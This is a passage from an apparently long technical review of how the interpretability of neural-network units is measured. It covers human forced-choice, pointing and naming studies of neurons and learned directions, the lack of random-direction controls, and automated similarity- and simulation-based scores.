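Photographs lost their advantage over feature visualisations here, mainly because no type of reference helped much. Participants with no references scored 60%, presumably by assuming that the most prominent thing in the picture matters. Zimmermann and colleagues tried some rules of this kind, and two of them (keep the main object visible, or cover the patch with less visual variation) reached about 63%. If the references settle the answer on a share k of trials, and people otherwise do as well as they would without references, then accuracy with references is 0.67 = k + (1 − k) × 0.60, so k is about 0.18.

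Accuracy was higher when the two patches had very different effects on the activation, so some of the difficulty comes from pairs with similar effects. A square of fixed size can also cover several things at once or only part of the thing that matters. Still, scores were much higher in the online replication of the forced-choice task, where participants chose between two different photographs and scored 84% with natural exemplars. A high forced-choice score therefore doesn't show that people know which part of an image a neuron responds to.

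### Pointing to a feature and naming it

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two tasks that offer no wrong option to eliminate. In one, participants see a new image and click where they think a feature appears. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words.

Colin and colleagues tested latents of sparse autoencoders trained on the final representations of six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and ViT-B, had learned from labelled images. The other four were foundation models, of which DINOv2 and DINOv3 had learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with text. For each network, they took the same 559 images and selected the three latents that contributed most to classifying each one. Removing repeats left between 545 and 1,305 latents per network. Participants saw a synthetic image, nine exemplars, and nine heatmaps showing where in each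 exemplar the latent was active. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 people.

To score a click, Colin and colleagues compute a heatmap for the new image. Let p be the share of pixels no hotter than the clicked one, and p_μ the corresponding share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

s = 0.5 × p/p_μ if p < p_μ, and s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ) otherwise.

If p_μ = 0.7, a click on a pixel at p = 0.91 scores 0.85 and one at p = 0.35 scores 0.25. A click on a pixel of average heat scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. But for the same p_μ, clicks spread evenly over the image would average 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.40. People don't click evenly, and they may well choose the main object, which could score above 0.5 even if they don't understand the latent.

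For the naming task, Colin and colleagues used about 300 latents per network and computed two scores. Plausibility is the similarity between a description and the most active regions of the nine exemplars, measured with a version of CLIP, which can compare text with images. Mismatched pairs average 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same latent. The table gives the median for each network. Its second localisation column is based on the same clicks, rescored with a different heatmap method.

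| Network | Localisation | Localisation, second heatmap | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.860 | 0.738 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S | 0.803 | 0.692 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | 0.797 | 0.722 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | 0.796 | 0.724 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | 0.714 | 0.578 | 0.253 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | 0.710 | 0.649 | 0.259 | 0.433 |

The two tasks rank the networks in much the same order. Localisation correlates with plausibility at r = 0.84 (p = 0.036) and with agreement at r = 0.82 (p = 0.046), and the plausibility and localisation rankings differ only by two swaps between neighbours. Colin and colleagues suggest that both tasks measure one stable property and that either might be enough on its own. With only six networks, I'd treat this only as promising. The order also depends somewhat on the heatmap. With the second heatmap method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrinks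 from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S falls behind both DINOv3 and CLIP.

The tasks can rank networks similarly and still disagree about individual latents. Colin and colleagues show some latents that people could locate but not describe accurately, and others that they described well but could not locate. To find out whether a particular direction is interpretable, a researcher would have to choose between the tasks or run both.

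Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their performance. They were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on localisation and agreement. Networks whose latents were active in small, concentrated regions did better on both tasks, perhaps because a small region is easier to point at and name.

### Which units these studies tested

| Study | Task | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues | Choose between two images | Neurons |
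| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021 | Choose between two covered copies | Neurons |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023 | Choose between two images | Neurons |
| Colin and colleagues | Point to a feature, or name it | Learned directions |

None of these studies tested random directions. The scores for neurons and learned directions also come from different tasks, so a localisation score of 0.80 can't be compared with a forced-choice accuracy of 80%. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 study that they assume features line up with individual neurons. They see people's better-than-chance performance as some support for this assumption, but accept that it doesn't rule out other arrangements.

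I think even that support is weak, because 50% is what a person would score by guessing, and a random direction could score much higher. Random directions can also have coherent exemplars when many neurons fire together, and participants could use them to choose the right query. The weak references would help too, because reversing an isotropic random direction gives another equally likely one, so its weak end is as likely to look coherent as its strong end. An accuracy of 80% on neurons is therefore compatible with either 55% or 80% on random directions.

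## Human comparisons of neurons with learned directions

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) gave people the same forced-choice task for neurons and for learned directions, so the scores are directly comparable. This study was separate from their pointing and naming experiments. They tested two convolutional image classifiers, ResNet-50 and the older VGG16. An earlier version of the paper, *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), covered only ResNet-50.

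### Pairing each neuron with a learned direction

Colin and colleagues used 80 neurons per network. The ResNet-50 neurons came from 43 layers and were based on the sample that Zimmermann and colleagues used in 2023. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activate it most and applied non-negative matrix factorisation to the layer's activations on those images. Let A be a table with one row per image and one column per neuron in the layer. The method looks for two smaller tables with no negative entries whose product comes as close as possible to A:

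A ≈ UW

Each of the ten rows of W is a direction in activation space, called a dictionary element. Each row of U gives the amounts of the ten elements that best reproduce one image's activation vector. These amounts are the elements' activations on that image. Unlike a dot product, an element's activation also depends on the other nine elements.

Colin and colleagues then chose the element that was strongest on the most images, and re-ranked the images by its activation. Suppose a neuron's top 300 images show 180 cats and 120 cars. The cats also activate neurons for fur and the cars also activate neurons for wheels, so the factorisation can represent cats and cars with separate elements. The cat element is strongest on more images, so it is paired with the neuron. Participants assigned to neurons would see a mixture of cats and cars, while those assigned to elements would see only cats.

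They recruited 481 people online, of whom 392 completed the study successfully, which included passing attention checks. Each person saw either neurons or elements in 40 trials, each about a different unit.

### Accuracy in the three experiments

Participants did better with learned directions in all three experiments. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Experiment | Learned directions | Neurons | Difference |
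|---|---|---|---|
| I: ResNet-50 | 83.5% ± 1.4 | 78.8% ± 1.5 | 4.7 |
| II: ResNet-50, with a control for image category | 85.1% ± 1.4 | 76.2% ± 1.6 | 8.9 |
| III: VGG16, with the same control | 81.5% ± 1.5 | 77.1% ± 1.6 | 4.4 |

All three differences are statistically significant. If people either know the answer or guess, the scores in Experiment II imply that they knew it on about 70% of trials with learned directions and 52% with neurons. This is a substantial improvement, but neurons were still often meaningful to them.

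The margins of error probably understate the uncertainty. About 66 people did 40 trials in each condition, and roughly 2,600 answers would give margins this size even if every unit were equally easy. The margins therefore seem to leave out the variation between units, which matters for conclusions about neurons other than these 80.

Scores also vary between studies by about as much as they vary between neurons and learned directions. Zimmermann and colleagues found an accuracy of 83.0% for ResNet-50 neurons. Colin and colleagues found 78.8%, which they treat as a replication because the units were not exactly the same. Comparing the 83.0% with Colin and colleagues' score for learned directions in Experiment I would have shown almost no difference between neurons and learned directions.

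The learned directions were easier to interpret than neurons and about as relevant to the network. Colin and colleagues removed each neuron or learned direction and measured how far the network's score for its answer fell. The average effects were about equal in ResNet-50 and slightly larger for learned directions in VGG16. The 2024 version of the paper claimed that networks rely significantly more on learned directions than on neurons, but the newer version claims only that they rely on learned directions no less.

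Colin and colleagues also report that the advantage of learned directions grows in deeper layers. Accuracy on learned directions rose with depth in both networks (r = 0.35 in ResNet-50 and 0.38 in VGG16). For neurons, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. But two correlations don't necessarily differ just because only one is significant. With fewer than 80 units in each condition, the gap between 0.38 and 0.24 could easily be due to chance, so the evidence for a growing advantage is weak in VGG16 and only somewhat better in ResNet-50.

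### Solving a trial by image category

Participants can sometimes answer correctly by recognising a category of object. Suppose a neuron detects fish scales. Its strong references will mostly show fish, and its weak references might all show dogs. If one query shows a fish and the other shows a dog, participants can easily answer correctly without noticing the scales. In one of Colin and colleagues' own trials, the weak references made it easy to see that the neuron did not detect monkeys, but it was hard to say what it did detect. Borowski and colleagues and Zimmermann and colleagues used the same kind of trial, so their scores may be inflated in the same way.

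In Experiment II, Colin and colleagues tried to match the categories of the strong and weak reference images. For each unit, they looked for nine images with the same ImageNet labels as the strong references among the 400 that activate the unit least. When they couldn't find enough, they widened the search using WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, so a search for one breed of spaniel might widen to all spaniels and then to sporting dogs. After at most four rounds they had matched all but one unit, which they dropped from both conditions.

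Accuracy on neurons fell by 2.6 ± 2.2 points, while accuracy on learned directions rose by 1.6 ± 2.0, which is compatible with no change. (These margins combine the published ones.) If people had relied on categories equally in both conditions, both scores should have fallen. Perhaps they had used categories mainly for neurons whose references had no clear pattern in common. It may also be easier to spot the scales when the weak references are fish whose scales don't show.

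Colin and colleagues checked the trials by hand and concluded that the control had only partly worked. One reason may be that the wider WordNet categories allow quite different animals on the two sides. An ImageNet label also names only one thing in a photograph. A fish in an angler's hands and a fish under water can have the same label, but people can easily tell the two photographs apart without knowing what the neuron detects.

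### How the basis changes the ranking of networks

ResNet-50 scored higher than VGG16 with learned directions (85.1% to 81.5%) but slightly lower with neurons (76.2% to 77.1%). The difference with neurons is well within the margins of error. A researcher would therefore judge ResNet-50 more interpretable after testing only learned directions, but about as interpretable as VGG16 after testing only neurons.

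In an earlier study by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, VGG16 scored 89.3% and ResNet-50 87.4% for neurons. Colin and colleagues say their result for learned directions contradicts this, but VGG16 also came out slightly ahead for neurons in their own data, so the two studies don't really conflict. The evidence for Colin and colleagues' ranking for learned directions is also modest. The reported p-value of 0.016 corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03.

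They suggest that ResNet-50's features are spread over more neurons, so that testing neurons one at a time underestimates how interpretable the network is. To check this, they measured how closely each element w lines up with a single neuron. The measure they use, due to Hoyer, is

(√n − Σ|wᵢ| / √(Σwᵢ²)) / (√n − 1)

where n is the number of neurons in the layer. It is 1 if the element is a single neuron and 0 if every neuron has equal weight. For the direction (0.6, 0.8) in the earlier invented example, it is about 0.03. The average was 0.40 in ResNet-50 and 0.45 in VGG16, a small but statistically clear difference in the expected direction.

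The paper's main text describes this as a sign of greater superposition in ResNet-50, while the abstract says only that the network's representations are "potentially more superposed". The caution seems right, because a layer could represent fewer features than it has neurons and still spread each feature over many neurons. Two networks are also too few to tell whether alignment with the neuron axes or some other difference between the networks explains the change in ranking.

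### What the pairing favours

Colin and colleagues fitted each learned direction to the top images of the neuron it was compared with, which makes sense if the aim is to find out whether a neuron mixes several patterns. They chose one of the ten elements by frequency, which they considered the least biased option. A random choice might have picked an element that captured only noise, which would have biased the comparison against the learned directions. Choosing the element that mattered most to the network's output would have biased it against the neurons, which they had not selected for importance.

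Selecting the learned direction by frequency still gives it an advantage in a task that measures how coherent its top images are. In a trained network, images with similar activation vectors tend to look alike, and the factorisation groups them together. Choosing the element that is strongest on the most images favours the largest group. There is no comparable selection for the neuron, because its references include everything that activates it strongly.

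The element also explains only part of what the neuron does. In the example with 180 cats and 120 cars, a person who understands the cat element can predict the neuron's response to a cat, but not to a car. They would need to learn both elements, and perhaps others, to predict the neuron's responses in general. The experiment shows that individual elements are easier to recognise than whole neurons, but it doesn't measure how much effort it takes to understand all the elements in a neuron.

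Grouping might improve the score regardless of the neuron. If one took the 300 top images of a random direction, factorised the activations and kept the most frequent element, the result might well look coherent too. Klindt and colleagues give some reason to expect this. In their simulated version of the forced-choice task, directions found by clustering were more predictable than neurons. They also found a gap in untrained networks, which have learned no features, so some of the advantage must come from the images and the clustering. However, they used a similarity measure in place of human judges, and people might respond differently.

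The pairing may also make the learned directions less clear, because it required fitting each dictionary to just 300 images selected using one neuron. Colin and colleagues suggest fitting dictionaries to a whole layer in future work. These dictionaries might contain clearer directions that don't match any single neuron's main pattern.

### Ordered and shuffled images in AlexNet

Dey and colleagues compared neurons with principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a layer's activations vary most. For each neuron or component in AlexNet, they picked points along its axis from low to high and found real image patches whose activation vectors were close to each point. Each of 22 participants saw this series twice, once in order and once shuffled, and chose the one that changed coherently from left to right, a task in which guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

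Principal components scored higher on average in every layer, with the largest differences in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers. This agrees with Colin and colleagues' result, even though the task is quite different and the directions were not fitted to any neuron's top images.

The result is also narrow, because Dey and colleagues compared the highest-variance components with the highest-variance neurons, and principal components are chosen to maximise variance. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, 42 components account for 80% of the variance, a share that takes 2,782 neurons to reach. Points far along a leading component are therefore more likely to have real images nearby than points far along a single neuron's axis, which would give a smoother series of patches. Testing covariance-matched random directions, which also tend to have high variance,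 would have shown whether people needed principal components or just any high-variance direction.

People could also pass this test by noticing that the patches get steadily darker, without being able to predict the component's activation on a new photograph.

### One rater's scores for a language model

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023, in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread) compared neurons with sparse autoencoder latents in a one-layer language model. The model had 512 MLP neurons, and the autoencoder learned 4,096 latents. One latent responds to Arabic script. It has weights of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activations match it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is only a small part.

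For a broader comparison, one of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, scored 162 latents and neurons without being told which were which. He first formed an interpretation from the text that activated the unit and the tokens it made the model more likely to predict. He then gave up to 3 points for his confidence in it, 5 for how well the activating tokens fitted, 3 for the predicted tokens and 3 for how specific the interpretation was, for a maximum of 14. (A further point was available only when the predicted tokens did not all fit.)

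The image studies above relied mainly on top images. Top examples can be a poor guide to a neuron's weaker activations, so Bricken and colleagues covered the whole activation range. They divided each unit's range from zero to its maximum into 11 equal intervals, drew examples uniformly across them, and had Jermyn score each interval separately. For a neuron with a maximum of 11, a token with activation 2.5 falls in the third interval.

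He scored 412 intervals. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning that he could not form any hypothesis about the typical neuron. The predicted tokens contribute at most 3 points, so they can't explain this gap. The interpretations fitted the latents' weaker activations less well than their stronger ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest this may be because some latents point at a slight angle to the correct direction.

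This difference is much larger than the one found in the forced-choice task with images, but the two results are hard to compare. Jermyn's score falls when a unit responds to several unrelated things, because a vague interpretation gets few points for specificity. But in a forced-choice task, a participant who sees cats and cars among the references can still pick the query with a cat. The data and networks also differ, so there's no way to tell how much of the larger gap comes from the scoring.

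It is also unclear whether other people would agree with the ratings, since they all came from one person, who was one of the researchers. Hiding the labels helped, but he may sometimes have been able to guess whether he was looking at a neuron or a latent, because the neurons were active on much more of the text. The 412 intervals came from only 162 units, so they are not independent observations. Bricken and colleagues had also excluded 460 latents that were never or almost never active, but this probably makes little difference, since adding about 13% more latents, all with poor scores, would barely change a median of 12. One person's idiosyncrasies are unlikely to explain a gap this large, though a second rater would have been an easy way to check.

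### The missing random directions

None of these three studies included random directions. A search found no human study that scored them, though one may exist, perhaps among older work on language models. Bricken and colleagues included hand ratings of latents from a network with randomised weights. These latents scored worse, but this control changes the network and still uses learned directions.

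This leaves two of the three comparisons untested on people. Neurons may be no easier to understand than random directions, and some of the advantage of learned directions may come from how researchers select images for them. Bau and colleagues found that neurons matched more concepts than rotated directions, but we can't combine that with Colin and colleagues' result because the two studies used different measures on different networks.

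The simplest way to fill the gap would be to add two conditions to Experiment II. One would show the top images of random directions. The other would factorise the activations on those images, as Colin and colleagues did for neurons, and show the most frequent element.

| Starting point | Shown as it is | After factorising its 300 top images |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Random direction | Untested | Untested |

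If random directions scored 60% without factorisation, people would find the network's own axes considerably easier to understand than arbitrary ones. If they scored 76%, the neuron basis would have no advantage on this task, and if they scored 85%, neither the neurons nor the factorisation would have improved on random directions. The other missing score, for factorisation starting from random directions, would show whether the starting point matters. If it were also 85%, the neuron would have served only to collect images, and a random direction would have worked just as well.

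The random directions should come from the same layers as the neurons, with every orientation equally likely. An element's activation can't go below zero, so its weakest images lack its pattern, whereas the lowest images for a random direction may share a pattern of their own. Taking the weak references in every condition from images with typical activations would remove this extra clue. Researchers could also count how often the same photographs recur across random directions, in case a few images with large activation vectors dominate. For the learned directions, they could fit the factorisation on half of the images and draw the test images from the other half.

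Testing more units would improve precision more than collecting more answers about each one. Suppose the true accuracies of units in a condition have a standard deviation of 12 points. With 80 units and 32 answers for each, the 95% margin on the difference between two conditions would be about 4.3 points. With 320 units and 8 answers for each, the same total number of answers, it would be about 2.8 points. Random directions are easy to generate, but a larger sample of neurons would need more than the 80 that Colin and colleagues used.

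The queries should also cover more than the highest activations. According to *Beyond Top Activations*, crowdsourced ratings are noisy and usually test only the inputs with the strongest activations. The paper proposes using a model to select the most informative inputs for people to judge, which cut the number of inputs needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 13. It also proposes a statistical method for combining unreliable ratings.

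A second task could deal with the category shortcut that Experiment II only partly removed. People would predict where in a new image a unit will be active, as in the pointing task described earlier. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, use this approach on sparse autoencoder latents. The task would work for both neurons and random directions in a convolutional layer, because both have an activation at every position.

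## Image-similarity scores in place of human judges

The 2023 forced-choice study of nine image classifiers cost at least $12,000 and covered fewer than 800 neurons. Comparing every neuron in a layer with thousands of other directions would be too expensive with human participants, so some researchers have replaced them with a measure of how similar two images are.

### A simulated participant and an index

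Klindt and colleagues wrote a program that does the forced-choice task. It compares each query with the nine strongly activating reference images and does not use the weakly activating ones. Each query's score is its highest similarity to any of the nine, and the program picks the query with the higher score.

Three kinds of similarity were tried. Colour similarity compares the average colours of two images. LPIPS, a perceptual measure, runs both images through an image classifier such as AlexNet and compares the activations at several layers. Category similarity is 1 if the images have the same label and 0 otherwise.

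The program often got almost every trial right, which made it hard to tell directions apart. Klindt and colleagues therefore relied mainly on an interpretability index, the average similarity between pairs of a direction's top M images, with M = 5:

II(u) = the average of sim(xⱼ, xₖ) over the pairs j ≠ k among the top M images

(Their printed formula also includes each image's similarity to itself and divides by M. This changes the scale but not the order of the directions.)

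Here are invented similarities for a neuron that responds to cats and cars, using four top images to keep the table small.

| | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Car 1 | Car 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | – | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Cat 2 | 0.8 | – | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Car 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | – | 0.7 |
| Car 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | – |

The similarities of the six pairs add up to 2.1, so the index is 0.35. If all four images were cats with similarities of about 0.8, the index would be about 0.8. The simulated participant's accuracy would hardly change, because in either case a new cat has a similarity of about 0.8 to one of the cats, much higher than a tree would have. Polysemanticity therefore lowers a neuron's score much more on the index than on the forced-choice task.

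### Neurons against five kinds of learned direction

Klindt and colleagues ran the program on the trials from the 2023 study and measured how well LPIPS predicted which image people chose. The area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, reached at most 0.71. The agreement was good only in the first two of ResNet-50's four main stages. The researchers found the same pattern in two other networks.

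For this reason they compared directions only in the first stage, using a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. They compared the layer's 256 neurons with directions from principal component analysis, independent component analysis, non-negative matrix factorisation, a sparse autoencoder, and K-means, which sorts the activation vectors into K groups and uses the centre of each group as a direction.

K-means scored highest, with an average index of −0.0159. The units are arbitrary, and values closer to zero mean more similar images. The best sparse autoencoder averaged −0.0188, which was still better than the neurons. Setting K to 128, 256 or 512 made no difference. Klindt and colleagues also split the neurons into the 128 with the highest index and the 128 with the lowest, and ran K-means on each half. The directions it found were about equally interpretable in both, so K-means could find coherent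 groups of images in the combined activations of neurons that individually had a low index.

K-means directions also did better in the simulated forced-choice task under all three similarity measures, even with images from closer to the middle of the activation range. Their advantage was largest for colour and smallest for categories. Much of the gain from K-means in this layer may therefore come from directions for greenish or bluish images, which people can understand but which carry little information about objects.

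K-means directions outperformed neurons even in an untrained network, so training did not create the gap. Training does seem to have changed what the directions respond to, since colour predicted the activations best before training and categories became more useful afterwards. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem with automated scores for language models.

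The gap also appeared in brain scans of people looking at photographs. The units in these scans are voxels, small cubes of brain tissue whose signals each combine the activity of many neurons. K-means can evidently improve on arbitrary mixtures of neurons, so its advantage does not show whether single neurons are better or worse than random directions.

### The machine interpretability score

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed a score that uses both sets of references. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a query q and the nine images in a set E. For strong references E⁺ and weak references E⁻, they compute

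Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

This is positive if the query looks more like the strong references. For a strong query q⁺ and a weak query q⁻, the estimated probability of choosing correctly is

p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The machine interpretability score is the average of p over 20 trials. DreamSim measures similarity by comparing the two images' representations in several vision networks, fine-tuned on human judgements of similarity. Zimmermann and colleagues fitted only one parameter, α, using 5% of the neurons that people had judged.

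They give α as 0.16 and probably divide by it, since dividing gives scores in the range they report. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying by 0.16 could not give a score above about 0.65. If Δ is 0.3 for the strong query and −0.1 for the weak one, then p = σ(0.4/0.16) = σ(2.5) = 0.92.

The score would also be 0.92 if Δ were 0 for the strong query and −0.4 for the weak one. Then the strong references would not help, and the program would succeed only by recognising the weak query. Reversing a direction swaps the strong and weak images in both the references and the queries, which leaves p unchanged. A cat detector therefore gets the same score as a direction whose activation is lowest on cats. People can also use the weak references this way, so the score shares this flaw with the human task.

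### How well it matches people

The machine scores correlated with human accuracy at 0.98 when averaged over each network and at 0.80 for individual neurons. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.82 for individual neurons, because the human scores for them are noisy.

The choice of similarity measure matters more for scores of individual neurons than for averages over networks. With LPIPS, which Klindt and colleagues used, the correlation with human scores fell to 0.50 for individual neurons, although network averages still matched human scores well. An LPIPS score for a single direction is therefore much less reliable than an average over a whole layer.

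Zimmermann and colleagues also tested the score's predictions on neurons that nobody had judged. They selected the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring neurons from each of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The average score was 0.99 for the high groups in both networks, and 0.63 and 0.59 for the low groups. They then gave the forced-choice task to 236 people. Accuracy was highest for the high-scoring neurons, lower for randomly chosen ones and lowest for the low-scoring ones. The overall correlation between score and accuracy was 0.85. This is strong evidence that the score can predict which neurons people will find easy or hard, though choosing extreme groups tends to raise the correlation.

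### Results for 835 networks

With a cheap score, Zimmermann and colleagues could test more than 70 million units in 835 image classifiers. They estimate that the same study with people would have cost over a billion dollars. Average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. (The figures of 89.3% for VGG16 and 87.4% for ResNet-50 in the previous section are scores of this kind, so they came from a program, not from participants.)

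More accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. Colin and colleagues found no correlation between performance and interpretability when they tested people on six vision transformers. But six networks are too few to rule out a correlation of that size, and the study tested sparse autoencoder latents instead of neurons.

The same pattern appeared during the training of a ResNet-50. The untrained network already scored above chance, apparently because its units responded to colour. The average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined as accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network learns simple features first and later replaces them with more complex ones.

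Wider layers also tended to score higher, as one might expect if features in narrow layers have to share neurons. But width often changes with depth, which was also related to the score, so this is only weak evidence for superposition.

Sparse autoencoders gave mixed results. In one GoogLeNet layer, the latents scored about the same as the neurons, possibly because the neurons' average of 0.912 left little room for improvement. In a ResNet-50 layer where the neurons averaged 0.854, the latents scored as high as 0.922. Zimmermann and colleagues report no human judgements of these latents.

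### The missing random directions

Neither study scored random directions. Klindt and colleagues came closest by adding pairs of neurons together after rescaling each neuron to the same mean and variance. For each pair they computed the "synergy":

II(a + b) − max[II(a), II(b)]

Most pairs had negative synergy, but this does not by itself show that neurons are more interpretable than mixtures of neurons, because synergy is positive only when the sum scores higher than the better of the two neurons. If sums and neurons had the same average score and the same spread, the sum would have the highest of the three scores only about a third of the time, and about two-thirds of the synergies would be negative. Comparing the average index for sums with the average for neurons would be more informative.

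In another test, they moved gradually from one K-means centre to another, and the index dropped sharply in between. This suggests that the centres are better than arbitrary mixtures of two centres, but the test didn't compare those mixtures with neurons. They also ranked images by distance from each point. A direction's activation is defined by a dot product, which can favour different images.

Testing random directions would take little compute. A researcher needs to run the images through the network only once, and can then compute the activation along any direction as a dot product. The researcher can also reuse the similarities between images. Zimmermann and colleagues scored all the units in a typical network in less than an hour on a graphics processor.

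### From neurons to arbitrary directions

Zimmermann and colleagues say that researchers can also use their score for arbitrary directions in activation space. The argument is that DreamSim processes only images, so its output for a given set is the same whether the images were chosen for a neuron or a random direction. If it matched human judgement for every possible set of images, a validation on neurons would apply fully to other directions.

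However, the human data include only the kinds of image sets that neurons select, and random directions may select different kinds. Their exemplars might share a composition or background that affects DreamSim but that people overlook. Suppose people scored 80% on neurons and 65% on random directions, while the program gave both 80%. The program's scores could still have a correlation of 0.80 with people's scores across neurons, because those data don't include random directions. The program could also underrate random directions. If a random direction's exemplars all contain a wheel somewhere, people may spot it even though the images as a whole look dissimilar.

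A fairly small human study could measure this error. Suppose the difference between machine and human scores has a standard deviation of 8 points across directions of the same kind. With human judgements of 80 random directions and the existing data on neurons, the 95% margin on the difference in average error between the two groups would be about 2 points. The program could then score thousands more directions with a known correction.

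A score can favour one kind of unit even if it matches people's judgements of images. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes a score that uses all the images in a dataset. The unit's activations are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the score is the average similarity of every pair of images, with each pair weighted by the product of its two activations. In a user study, people chose which of two sets of images was more focused on a single thing. The majority choice matched the score in 79.0% of cases. Agreement was 55.7% when the two sets had similar scores and 93.5% when their scores were far apart.

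The best original units in the layers tested scored 0.01, while the best sparse autoencoder latents scored between 0.57 and 1.00. Sparsity probably explains much of this gap. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 on ten koala photographs and 0 on 990 others. Only pairs of koalas have any weight, so if their similarity is 0.9, the latent scores 0.9. Now take a unit with the same exemplars. It also has an activation of 1 on the koalas, but 0 on one other photograph and 0.5 on the remaining 989. Pairs of koalas make up only 0.04% of the total weight, so the score is close to the average similarity of all images, say 0.01.

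Many of the original units in this comparison were residual-stream coordinates. These tend to be active on almost every image, as random directions do, so random directions would probably score about 0.01 as well. We could learn little about the exemplars of either group from such a tie. The threshold control described earlier would make the comparison fairer.

### One vision network judging another

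Using a vision network to measure similarity adds another risk, because it may represent images in much the same way as the network under study. If both networks produce similar activations for images that share a texture, a direction for that texture will get a high score even if people see only unrelated objects. The risk is greatest for directions found by K-means clustering, which groups images with similar activation vectors. In early layers, where many networks respond to similar colours and edges, a second network would probably rate those images as similar too. This could explain part of the K-means advantage that Klindt and colleagues found, including the gap in untrained networks.

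The model that computes the similarity scores can be closely related to the network being scored. *From What to How* (2025) uses one version of CLIP to score sparse autoencoder latents from another version, based on the 20 images that activate each latent most. DreamSim also draws on networks with CLIP-style training, and the 835 networks include versions of CLIP. DreamSim's close match with human rankings makes a large bias towards CLIP's neurons unlikely, but that match was checked only for neurons, not for other directions. Repeating a comparison with several unrelated similarity models would help, although they might all differ from people in the same way.

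Image similarity is also a poor substitute for other automated measures. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tested several scores on sparse autoencoders for vision networks, including the activation-weighted similarity score and one based on predicting activations from a written explanation. These two scores were at most moderately correlated.

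## Scoring a written explanation by simulating activations

For language models, the usual automated score measures how well a written explanation predicts a neuron's activations. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI developed this procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) and ran it on all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They also used it to search for directions that are easier to explain than neurons.

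### From activations to a score

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of class notes, describes how Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain what a neuron in GPT-2 XL responds to. They ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text and kept the 20 that activated the neuron most. They showed these to GPT-4, the explainer, as a list of tokens (words or parts of words), each next to its activation. The activations were whole numbers from 0 to 10, with negative values counted as 0. GPT-4 then wrote a short explanation of the neuron.

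A third model, the simulator (also GPT-4), takes only the explanation and some text as input and predicts the neuron's activation on every token. Each prediction is an average of the possible activation values, weighted by the probabilities the simulator assigns to them. If it assigns 50% to 0, 30% to 5 and 20% to 10, the predicted activation is 3.5.

The simulation score is the correlation between the true activations aₜ and the simulated ones sₜ, over all the tokens in the scoring text:

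r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(sₜ − s̄)²]

Here ā and s̄ are the averages. In an invented example, the explanation is "words connected with dogs" and the text is one short sentence.

| | The | dog | chased | a | cat | past | the | kennel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Both rows average 2. The sum in the numerator is 64, and the squared differences from the average add up to 64 for the true activations and 96 for the simulated ones. The score is therefore 64/√(64 × 96) = 0.82. It is below 1 because the simulator missed the cat and predicted too much for the kennel. Halving all the predictions would not change the score, since correlation does not depend on scale.

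Squaring the score gives the share of the variation in the true activations that the simulated activations account for, once they are rescaled to fit best. A score of 0.8 means they account for 64% of the variation, and a score of 0.147 means about 2%.

Bills and colleagues mostly scored explanations on a pooled set of strongly activating and randomly chosen fragments (top-and-random scoring). This choice can affect which directions score higher. In principle, they preferred to put the simulated activations back into the model and measure how its output changed, but this took a lot of compute, and they found correlation a reasonable substitute.

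### Why a score can be low

Sometimes the explanation is wrong. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* compares GPT-4's explanations of the same neurons under different prompts. For neuron 541 in layer 5, one prompt produced "words ending in 'amy'", which was rated 4.2, and another produced "adjectives related to texture", which was rated 2.6. Both explanations could have come from the same examples, since "creamy" and "foamy" fit either one. For another neuron, the texture explanation might have been the correct one. The paper also uses puzzles with known correct explanations, which can test the explainer without a simulator.

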